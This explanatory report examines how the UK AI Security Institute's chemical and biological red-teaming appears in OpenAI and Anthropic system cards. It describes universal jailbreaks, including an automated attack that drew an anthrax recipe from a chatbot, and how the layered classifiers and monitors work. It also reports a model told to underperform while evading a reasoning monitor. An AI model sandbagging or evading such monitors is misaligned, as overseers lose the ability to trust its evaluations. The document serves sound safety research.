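# UK AI Security Institute chemical and biological testing in AI developers' system cards

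## The institute, system cards and the two kinds of test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a British government research body that tests advanced AI models for risks to national security and public safety. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI give it access to some of their models before release and later mention the testing publicly. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it had "benefited immensely" from voluntary testing by the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Such a statement shows that testing took place, but its significance depends on which of two very different tests the institute ran and what the developer still had to decide when the results came in.

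### A research body without powers of compulsion

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in November 2023 at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The idea came from a Downing Street meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times profile reprinted in The Star, a Malaysian newspaper. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, described the institute to Parliament as the first body of its kind in the world. Narayan said its job is to study what the most advanced systems can do, help developers strengthen security before release and give the government independent evidence.

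The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The name change accompanied a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. The AI Now Institute, in *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), interpreted this as a turn towards defence and national security. A ministerial statement ten days later, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), also emphasised national security and crime. Chemical and biological weapons remained part of the institute's work. Answering for the government in the House of Lords, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, listed "cyber and chemical-biological risks" first among the dangers the institute studies.

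The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the summer of 2026, when the government decided to break up that department and move the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced the move on 22 July. The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The web page for that letter, dated 30 November, still names the old department. Jade Leung, who helped set up the institute, stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September to become vice-chair, as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) had announced.

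The AI Security Institute's staff is small for a government body but large for this field. The Star's profile put it at roughly 100 people in May 2026, drawn from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, while the institute's website reports more than 100 technical staff alone. The profile also reports £360 million of government money for the institute, compared with about $10 million for CAISI in 2026. It gives no period for the British figure, so the two are not directly comparable, but the institute is clearly better funded.

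Neither headcount shows how many of the staff are chemists or biologists. The Star describes a red team (a group that simulates attacks on AI systems), led by the computer scientist Xander Davies, that tries to get weapons instructions out of chatbots. It also reports that the institute works closely with Britain's national security agencies, which is probably what a private tester would find hardest to match. Anthropic pointed out that governments have their own knowledge of the plans and intentions of people who might seek such weapons. A tester with that knowledge can concentrate on the steps where an attacker would most need help. But the institute's researchers do not receive information about how developers trained their leading models.

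All this testing is voluntary. When asked about compulsory tests, Narayan (2025) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that the institute evaluates models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration" with developers, and had tested more than 30 since November 2023. Three months earlier, an MP had asked about statutory powers for the institute. Clark (2025), a minister, replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use.

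Ministers have since become more open to legislation but have not produced any. The government's legislative programme of May 2026 had no separate AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). In July the AI minister told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions" open in a September letter to a parliamentary committee. By October the minister was promising to "legislate wherever necessary" (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*).

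On 17 November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the institute could not compel companies to share models and relied on their goodwill, which a 17-day interruption of access that autumn had put in doubt. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, the prime minister only asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's expertise for independent evaluation.

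### What a system card is

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. The developer writes all of it, including the parts about other people's tests. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a product that can browse the web and run code on a user's behalf. It starts with routine checks for hateful content and invented facts, then discusses attacks hidden in web pages, and ends with a long assessment of whether the product could contribute to catastrophic harm. Several outside groups, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, contributed tests to that assessment.

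Anthropic says it publishes results on dangerous capabilities to inform society about what AI can do as models improve. A card also lets a company show that it followed its own safety policy, which matters when few outsiders can check. But the company chooses what to include. OpenAI left the details of some successful attacks on ChatGPT agent out of the card to avoid helping future attackers. That reason is sensible, but such omissions mean a reader cannot tell from a short entry whether the testers found little or the developer withheld a lot.

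### Why biology and chemistry, and what "uplift" means

Anthropic gives two reasons for testing general-purpose chatbots specifically for biological weapons risks, even though fraud and hacking are far more common. The first is that a biological attack could spread well beyond its initial target. The second is that synthetic DNA has become cheaper and standard laboratory equipment easier to buy, so public safety now depends more on potential attackers lacking the necessary knowledge. Anthropic still considers such attacks low-probability, high-impact events.

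Chemistry usually gets less attention than the phrase "chemical and biological" suggests. OpenAI puts the two in one category but gives priority to biological tests, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and uses those results to rate the whole category. A rating for "biological and chemical" risk may therefore be based mostly on biology.

The tests try to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the means they already have, usually the internet. A model that only recites textbook facts provides almost none. Anthropic measured uplift in several controlled trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude, Anthropic's model, with the safeguards removed. Biodefence experts marked the plans against a detailed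 rubric. Participants with Claude 4 models, and with Claude Opus 4 in particular, scored much higher than the internet group and made substantially fewer errors that would cause a plan to fail.

Someone with a good written plan is still far from having a weapon. In 2024 Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial using basic protocols and saw no sign of uplift. All eight participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. The trial was too small to settle much, but Anthropic took it as a hint that tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists seldom write down, may be less of a barrier than many people assume. Anthropic later co-sponsored a larger laboratory study.

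Uplift also depends on who is asking. A novice needs help with steps that any trained biologist already knows, whereas an expert gains only if the model saves time or contributes something new, such as the design of an unfamiliar agent. OpenAI considered both novices and experts when it assessed ChatGPT agent. Seven specialists each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already had laboratory experience and judgement. Beginners would still lack practical skills, and the model made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. A separate group of experts, from the contractor Signature Science, found no significant uplift in designing new threats beyond what existing resources offered.

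### Testing what a model can do, and testing whether its safeguards hold

Capability testing measures what a model can do, usually with some or all of its safeguards removed. In one of OpenAI's tests, for example, the testers take a published laboratory protocol, introduce a serious mistake, describe the failed result and ask the model how to fix the procedure. The test has 108 questions. Among 19 scientists with doctorates who took it, the median score was 42%. ChatGPT agent scored higher than OpenAI's other models but below the median scientist.

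For tests like this, developers often use a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Otherwise a refusal would count as a wrong answer, and the score would not show whether the model lacked the knowledge or refused to give it.

Safeguard testing starts from the protected model and tries to obtain help that the model should withhold. OpenAI has a harmless version of this too, in which it gives a model a password, tells the model not to reveal it, and then tries to trick the model into revealing it. The password is worthless, so the test checks only whether the protection holds.

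In weapons testing, the tester tries to get dangerous instructions from a model, and an input that gets past its safeguards is called a jailbreak. The Star describes the institute's red team attempting one in May 2026. The team asked a chatbot for help making anthrax, and it refused. The team then used its own algorithm to send the chatbot thousands of automated prompts, until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe.

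That chatbot failed a safeguard test. The jailbreak alone does not show how capable the chatbot is, because the recipe might not have worked or might have told a trained person nothing new. A model may also refuse everything the testers try and still have expert knowledge, which becomes available to anyone who finds a jailbreak after release, or who steals the model and trains the refusals out of it. A low capability score makes weak safeguards less worrying for now, but it is not evidence that they are strong.

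Reassuring results from either kind of test also share a weakness, because they show only that the testers did not find something. OpenAI describes its capability scores as a lower bound, because better prompting or further training might bring out more capability. SecureBio's testing of ChatGPT agent shows how easily a score can come out too low. The product apparently changed during the testing. It stopped carrying out long chains of searches and calculations and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. On the affected questions, it scored below o3, an older OpenAI model. Safeguard testing has a similar limit, because later attackers may have more time than the testers and will certainly be more numerous.

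### Thresholds, and what changes when a developer treats one as reached

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. The developer defines the threshold in advance, tests each new model and then judges whether the evidence meets the definition. OpenAI's policy is the Preparedness Framework, and in 2025 its "High" level for biology and chemistry meant that a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm.

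OpenAI first applied that level to ChatGPT agent in July 2025, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the product met the definition. All the models tested beat a strong individual expert (63%) but not the experts' consensus answers (80%) on questions about practical know-how that is hard to find in print. ChatGPT agent beat the human average of 40% on virology troubleshooting, but so did GPT-4o, a much older model. OpenAI argued that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that a series of small improvements can take a model past it even if no single improvement seems to. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) applied the same precaution, in almost the same words, to the reasoning version of GPT-5.

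In May 2025, Anthropic had also responded to uncertainty about a model's risks by adding protections, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. The company said it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education who were trying to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Both companies released their models with added protections. Anthropic used classifiers with Claude Opus 4, which are separate models that check inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous information. In September 2025, it used them only for the Claude Opus 4 family. OpenAI activated the safeguards its framework requires at the High level and had human testers try to bypass the biological ones.

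A capability test by the institute can help a developer judge how close a model is to a threshold, and a safeguard test can show whether the extra protections work. Safeguard tests matter more once a company has switched on those protections as a precaution. Further evidence that the model is dangerous then changes little unless it points to a higher threshold, whereas a working jailbreak exposes a gap in the protections the company relied on to release the model.

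## Capability testing: what developers report and what the public can check

The public often learns about the institute's capability tests from a sentence or two in a system card. Those sentences can report four things: that the institute had access to the model, that it ran tests, what it found, and which decision its findings affected. A developer can truthfully report the first two and leave out the rest. For example, Anthropic's praise for the institute's testing in 2025 implies that the results were useful but doesn't include any of them.

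### Outside testers in the GPT-5 card

In a short passage of its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that the institute and CAISI had early access to gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of the model, and evaluated its "cyber and biological and chemical capabilities, as well as safeguards". OpenAI reported that the institute had found several jailbreaks, including one that got past every layer of protection. It gave no results for the biology and chemistry tests, so a reader cannot tell whether the institute thought GPT-5 more dangerous than earlier models. OpenAI also did not say how long the capability tests took or whether the institute used a helpful-only version.

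OpenAI explained that it applied its High level to the model mainly to prepare the organisation for later, more capable updates, and it did not link that choice to the institute's work. The passage crediting the institute is easy to miss because it appears in the chapter on safeguards, while the pages on biological capabilities describe only one outside evaluation, by SecureBio.

The same card has a much fuller account of tests by METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. METR spent three weeks studying the model's ability to act on its own, not its knowledge of biology. OpenAI gave it the background information it asked for and, in some tests, access to the model's written reasoning. METR estimated that gpt-5-thinking had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 2 hours 15 minutes, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes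 for o3. It tentatively concluded that the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to mislead them strategically about its abilities, or to copy itself and operate outside human control.

These details give readers specific grounds for questioning the results. The time estimate has a very wide margin of error, from 65 minutes to four and a half hours. METR also disclosed that its confidence rested partly on assurances from OpenAI, such as that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities. It added that if it had found serious risks, the best time to act would already have passed, because a dangerous model can do harm before release, either inside the company or after being stolen.

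The closest comparison for biology is SecureBio's contribution to the card. SecureBio ran each of its evaluations ten times, on a version of gpt-5-thinking dated 13 July and a helpful-only version dated 26 July. On its Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, the ordinary version scored 41.4%, compared with 22.6% for human experts. Overall, SecureBio found the model about as capable as o3.

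One odd result shows why published figures are useful. On a test about human pathogens, the helpful-only version scored 42.9% and the ordinary version, which rarely refused to answer, scored 53.7%. The two versions of o3 showed a similar gap. OpenAI did not explain it, but one possibility is that training a model not to refuse also reduces its ability. If so, tests on helpful-only versions may understate the danger. The institute may have met the same problem when it tested GPT-5, but readers cannot tell from the credit.

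### The 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The institute's part in such testing was public well before GPT-5. In June 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had shared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the institute before release. When Anthropic upgraded the model that October, the institute tested it jointly with its American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute. *Joint Pre-Deployment Test* (November 2024), their technical report, covers biology, cyber abilities, software and AI development, and safeguards, but not chemistry. Each institute ran its own tests, and both gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release.

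For biology, the American institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. It chose five of the eight categories:

- 600 questions on reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences
- 33 on complex molecular cloning, which means assembling and copying pieces of DNA
- 108 on understanding and fixing laboratory protocols
- 181 on figures and 244 on tables from research papers

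On the sequence and cloning questions, the model could write and run Python code with specialist biology software, because the human experts it was compared with also had tools. With this software, it did slightly better than the experts on sequences. It roughly matched them on tables and did significantly worse on cloning, protocols and figures. The software raised its sequence score significantly but had no clear effect on its cloning score.

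The two institutes acknowledged that they had tested ordinary research skills, not knowledge of biological weapons. They had also spent far less on running the model than a human expert would have cost, so more attempts or better tools might have raised the scores. Multiple-choice questions let a model reach the right answer by ruling out wrong ones, and the institutes recommended open-ended questions and laboratory studies with human participants. OpenAI's protocol test uses the 108 protocol questions in open-ended form. The institutes also warned against treating any of the findings as a verdict on whether the model was safe to release.

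As is commonly reported, only the American biology results came out. The report confirms that both institutes assessed the model's biological abilities, but says the UK institute is "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". It gives no reason.

The UK institute disclosed much more about its cyber tests in the same report. It gave the model 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and sorted them by the skill a person would need to solve them. With ten attempts at each, the model solved 90% of the technical non-expert challenges and 36% of the cybersecurity apprentice challenges. The institute also described several of the tasks. It clearly had no general objection to publishing results about a named model, and withheld detail only on biology.

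### OpenAI's cards in 2026

OpenAI's 2026 cards devote more space to the institute, but for different work. The contents list of the GPT-5.6 card has separate headings for the institute's evaluations of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and monitorability (whether people can detect bad behaviour by watching the model's reasoning and actions). OpenAI used the same two headings in September for GPT-6 Astra.

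The biological and chemical part of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not credit the institute, and the only outside evaluation of biological capabilities it describes is again SecureBio's. The card therefore offers no evidence of biological or chemical testing by the institute, though the institute may have run such tests and reported privately, or OpenAI may have left the work out.

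The institute's section on monitorability shows how much detail a card can include. The institute measured how well Astra could control its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Astra followed an instruction about the form of that reasoning in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The institute also reported that it had little time and could not finish testing Astra on longer tasks with tools, and it made no claim about whether Astra was monitorable overall. A similar paragraph on biology would give the public far more information than the GPT-5 credit did.

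Trust in a biology score also depends on whether testers can detect deliberate failure. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate failures, whereas it caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes a low score less reassuring unless the testers explain how they checked for deliberate failure. Astra was following instructions, so the result is not evidence that it hid its abilities in real tests.

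Scores also depend on how testers count refusals. On a 60-question test of know-how that is hard to find in print, Astra scored 63%. Counting every refusal as a correct answer, which OpenAI does to get a cautious upper estimate, raised the score to 90%. OpenAI's warning level for that test is 80%, so the treatment of refusals determines whether Astra reached it. On virology troubleshooting, OpenAI reported 55.8% before that adjustment and 63.1% after it. SecureBio, which ignores questions the model refuses, got 57.8% on its own run of the test. All three virology figures are defensible, but readers need to know how each one treats refusals.

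OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) highlights several new biology tests. In one, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict whether each experiment would support a given hypothesis. In another, the outside group Sequitur Research had GPT-6.2 Astra modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory.

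*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), discusses a finding by the institute under alignment, which is not evidence either way about biological testing. On biology, he notes slightly lower scores on the tests for OpenAI's High level and a small net gain on those for the next level up. He worries that the model might be recognising the tests and holding back.

OpenAI's practice is no guide to that of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or Microsoft, which may credit the institute differently.

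### Could the institute publish more without helping attackers?

The main argument for withholding results is that details could help someone build a weapon. OpenAI gave this reason in the GPT-6 Astra card for leaving out three attack scenarios it had developed and used to test its safeguards. Each scenario had a different pathogen and type of attacker. OpenAI called them possible "information hazards" but shared them with selected outside parties.

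That argument probably applies more strongly to the institute, because it works closely with national security agencies. Its choice of questions could reveal which routes to a weapon the government considers most practical. Scores for each step could show an attacker where a particular model would help most.

Biology also has no equivalent of the software patch, which makes delayed publication workable in cybersecurity. When Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, OpenAI reported them to the software's maintainers and withheld the product names while the systems might remain unpatched. Once a maintainer has repaired a flaw, publishing it does much less harm.

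But none of this explains why a card should omit the dates of a test, the version of the model or the tester's general conclusion. Without these details, outsiders cannot check the card's statement that a government tester examined the model, yet the developer still benefits from the tester's reputation. Readers have to assume that the tests were serious and that the developer paid attention to the results.

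SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, shows how much a tester can disclose. SecureBio received access on 26 October, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. It tested several versions of the model, some with full protections, one with the biological classifiers off and one with no biological safeguards. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods.

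With the classifiers off, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on virology, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra, but it did worse on molecular biology. SecureBio also tested whether the model could get dangerous DNA orders past the screening that commercial suppliers use. The version without safeguards scored 69.8%, slightly below its predecessor's 72.8%. SecureBio concluded that there had been no distinct jump in biological capability. The GPT-5 credit does not include a judgement of this kind.

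SecureBio also reported that, with the classifiers off, the first version it received refused only 2.1% of the screening-evasion requests, though earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio told OpenAI, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every one. SecureBio's report therefore covers all four parts of a credit, including a change that followed from a finding. The scores and the short description of the model's behaviour would be of little use to an attacker.

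SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* takes a similar approach to a more worrying result. A version of the model without safeguards found a way past certain DNA screening systems, though SecureBio judged that the method would be inconvenient to carry out in practice. The public learns from the report that the risk is real and roughly how serious it is.

SecureBio's openness has limits, however. Its report on GPT-6.2 Astra appeared two weeks after the release, and outsiders cannot repeat the most important tests because OpenAI has not released the version without safeguards. They can still compare SecureBio's account with OpenAI's. SecureBio is a nonprofit and presumably has fewer secrets to protect than a government body, so its example does not prove that the institute could publish as much.

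The institute's own cyber work is stronger evidence that it could publish more. On 1 December 2026, two weeks after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, it published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. Both models broke into a simulated company network in which the designers had deliberately left no way in. The institute named the models and explained that it had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results did not describe what ordinary users could do. It had earlier published cyber evaluations of GPT-5.5 and of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports.

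A public statement that a named model can break into a well-defended network is almost as alarming as a virology score. If the institute can publish that statement, the risk of helping attackers does not seem enough reason to withhold every headline result in biology. The comparison is weaker for test details, because a simulated network endangers nobody, whereas a realistic biological test may involve a real pathogen. Testers can sometimes use harmless substitutes, however, as Sequitur did.

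The institute has also published a general report on the capabilities of advanced AI. In a government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Jade Leung called it the "most robust public evidence from a government body so far" on how quickly AI is advancing. A report on overall progress is useful to policymakers, but it does not replace results on a particular model around the time of its release.

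### Standards for reporting the tests

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for how developers report dangerous-capability tests, beginning with chemical and biological benchmarks. The group included people from METR, SecureBio, Stanford and the research organisation GovAI. They argued that the public needs to know what an evaluation tests, how the testers carried it out and how the results informed decisions.

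By that measure, OpenAI documents its own biology tests far better than it documents the institute's. The GPT-6 Astra card gives the number of questions in OpenAI's virology test (322), the scoring rule, the results of 36 human experts and the score at which OpenAI becomes concerned. For the institute's biological and chemical tests of GPT-5, OpenAI identified only the subject. STREAM's initial focus on benchmarks may limit its effect here, because a government team may also rely on experts questioning the model by hand.

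Describing the method also helps outsiders judge whether a test was sound. In one of the protein tests that OpenAI retired with GPT-6 Astra, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI had not told it that only one was correct, but some versions of the model worked this out from a label in the test software that contained "single_true". OpenAI found the mistake and disclosed it. A secret government test could contain a similar flaw, and only the institute and perhaps the developer could notice it.

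A follow-up study, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), used the STREAM framework to compare reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It covered these three because they were among the most detailed available. Such comparisons put some pressure on developers, but they assess what a company writes about its models, and a company may not be free to publish a government tester's findings.

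SecureBio aims to follow AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments, and its full technical report on GPT-6.2 Astra includes a review of its own work against the standard. The institute could do something similar without publishing any dangerous questions. It could give the dates of its access, the versions it tested, whether it covered chemistry as well as biology, its broad conclusion, and what it withheld and why.

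## Safeguard testing: the access given and the changes made

OpenAI and Anthropic have published much more about the institute's safeguard tests than about its capability tests. On 12 September 2025 each company explained how it had worked with the institute and CAISI, OpenAI in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

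The institute published its own brief account a day later, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The institute confirmed that both companies had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards, but it published no findings. Nearly everything the public knows about these tests therefore comes from the companies that built the safeguards.

### The layers an attacker has to beat

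In the summer of 2025, OpenAI had several layers of protection against biological misuse, and a jailbreak could get past some but not others. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse all help with weapons, and to give no detailed, usable help on research with both peaceful and harmful uses. A small, fast classifier checked whether a conversation concerned biology. If it did, a monitor, which was a slower reasoning model, assessed how dangerous the content was and could block it. Automated systems and human reviewers also looked for people who repeatedly sought dangerous content, and OpenAI could ban them.

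None of these layers was reliable alone. The ChatGPT agent card reports that training alone produced safe answers to about 88% of a set of difficult prompts that biologists wrote to elicit unsafe answers. The classifier caught 96% of biology-related content, and the monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately hard set.

The institute's task was to find universal jailbreaks, which worried OpenAI most. OpenAI expected that anyone building a weapon would need the model's help repeatedly over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that kept working mattered more than a single leaked answer.

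### What the companies gave the testers

| Access | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased safeguards | Prototypes | Prototypes |
| Models with protections removed | Helpful-only versions | A range, from unprotected to fully protected |
| Internal content policy | Guidance on biological misuse | Specific prohibited requests and marking criteria |
| View inside the monitoring | The monitor's written reasoning | Live classifier scores |
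| Other help | Some protections and account bans switched off | Design details, known vulnerabilities and internal reports |

With a prototype, testers can find a flaw before anyone is in a position to exploit it. An outsider can start only after release.

Testers can also use an unprotected model to check whether a jailbreak damages the model's answers. Some jailbreaks make the answers worthless, which testers can detect by comparing them with the unprotected model's answers. The research organisation FAR.AI, for example, found a possible way past GPT-5's monitoring, but the quality of the answers fell substantially. Anthropic added that its testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences.

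Without the company's content policy, testers may report as a failure something that the company allows. The policy also limits what the test can show. The institute worked from requests that OpenAI supplied, and "biological misuse" meant misuse as OpenAI's policies defined it. Its results therefore show how well the safeguards enforced the policy, not whether the policy prohibited the right things. OpenAI listed grey areas in the policy as a remaining risk, because experts disagree about them.

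The testers' biggest advantage was probably being able to see how the monitoring judged their requests. A tester who can read the monitor's reasoning can learn why a request failed, and one who can see a classifier's score can tell whether a new attempt came closer to getting through, while an outsider learns only that the request failed.

Switching off account bans simply let testers keep working. When people on a testing platform run by the company Gray Swan attacked GPT-5, the system blocked them about once every four messages, and an ordinary user blocked that often could expect to lose their account.

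### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

The institute began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It attacked a prototype and reported what it found, OpenAI strengthened the system, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met roughly once a week. OpenAI also built special versions of the system so that the institute could follow up earlier results.

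This testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by correcting how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its classifiers further. It also used universal jailbreaks that the institute had found to test later versions of the monitoring. Testing the complete product was especially useful because it exposed configuration mistakes that let content in or out unchecked. OpenAI wrote only that "some" reports led to each kind of repair, so it is unclear whether every report led to a change.

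OpenAI's ChatGPT agent card reports seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and patching. The early rounds used o3 and an older set of safeguards rather than the finished product, and the attacks later also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. The card's wording leaves some doubt about whether CAISI, which also had early access, contributed to the seven, but the surrounding sentences are about the UK institute.

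OpenAI patched all seven and promised to share the updated system with the institute for further testing. When the system card was published, OpenAI said the patches worked, but the institute had not publicly confirmed this.

GPT-5 used the same classifier and monitor as ChatGPT agent, so it presumably benefited from those repairs. But the institute's jailbreaks still got past the refusals that OpenAI had trained into GPT-5, without making its answers worse. The monitor flagged the resulting answers in most cases. One jailbreak got past every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI wrote on the day of the release that it "is being patched".

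Other testers of GPT-5 did less damage:

- Nineteen biologists spent about 380 hours on it and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that only three contained information of practical use for weapons, and that the monitor would have blocked all three.
- People on Gray Swan's platform made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality reports. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and found that the monitor would have blocked 58, while the other two were marking errors.
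- FAR.AI spent 80 hours and found no attack that both beat every layer and produced good answers.

In the card, OpenAI credits only the institute with a complete jailbreak that left the answers intact. This suggests that the special access was worth giving. The result is weak evidence that the institute's staff were more skilled than the other testers, because they also had months to learn the system. OpenAI does not say how many hours they spent.

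### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it used to protect Claude Opus 4. The institutes tested successive versions on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and kept finding weaknesses afterwards. Anthropic was in daily contact with them during critical phases. Anthropic's post does not mention biological or chemical weapons, although the classifiers were meant to block help with them.

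The most important finding was a sophisticated universal jailbreak that the classifiers failed to detect. Anthropic decided that the attack exposed a class of vulnerability and "fundamentally" restructured its safeguards to address it. This is the largest change in either company's account, and a better response than blocking only that attack, which often leaves similar attacks working.

Anthropic patched some of the other weaknesses and improved its detection of others. At least one finding was still unresolved when the post appeared. The testers had recently used an automated system to produce another universal jailbreak, which Anthropic was using to improve the safeguards.

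Anthropic attributes the findings to "government red-teamers" without specifying which institute found what, so the restructuring cannot be credited to the UK institute. The decisive jailbreak may have come from CAISI. The post also does not give the number of attacks or rounds, or estimate how much harder the new design is to break.

### What privileged access can show

OpenAI did publish such an estimate and attributed it to the institute. OpenAI reported that, according to the institute, the full system became substantially stronger during the collaboration. Towards the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI concluded that its monitoring would probably notice a real attacker and that the attacker would eventually lose the account.

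The institute could not test that conclusion directly, because OpenAI had switched off its bans. Some other evidence for it comes from the testing of ChatGPT agent, when OpenAI sent two days of its testers' traffic through its normal enforcement process. Every active tester was queued for human review, and staff banned all of their accounts. But OpenAI did not report whether any of them had spread their attempts over several accounts, a tactic listed in its own threat model.

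A test with privileged access is harder for safeguards to withstand than most real attacks would be. An attacker who cannot see the monitor's reasoning will need longer to find the same flaw and may never find it, so "seven universal attacks" does not necessarily mean seven methods that any user could have discovered.

The time an expert needs to discover a jailbreak is only a partial measure of safety, because once someone shares the jailbreak, people with no special skill or access can copy it. OpenAI watches social media for shared jailbreaks and pays selected researchers to report them. In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic treats highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks as a separate threat.

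Repairing one flaw does not show that no others remain. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, the newer one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. However, the institute had still found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. In February 2026, it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star was still reporting major safety gaps in every leading model the institute had examined.

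### Biological safeguards in 2026

OpenAI's 2026 publications still include the institute's safeguard tests, but the results they report are about cyber attacks. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes several rounds of testing and repair. The institute could read the monitor's reasoning and the policy's exact wording, and it received live feedback from the classifiers. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours.

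OpenAI reported no corresponding result for biology, so it is again unclear whether the institute tested the biological safeguards. Digital Watch reported that the institute's safeguard finding on GPT-5.5 that spring was also a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse.

In the safeguards chapter of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI credits SecureBio and four private testing organisations, but not the institute. The private organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, so the institute has no pre-release findings on that model.

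Most of the recent public evidence on OpenAI's biological safeguards therefore comes from SecureBio and OpenAI itself. SecureBio's BioTIER test measures whether a system refuses dangerous biological requests and answers harmless ones. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk requests, whereas the best systems refuse more than 90%. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9%, but it answered fewer harmless requests (95.3%, down from 99%). A failure to refuse is not always dangerous, because some answers contain little that would help an attacker.

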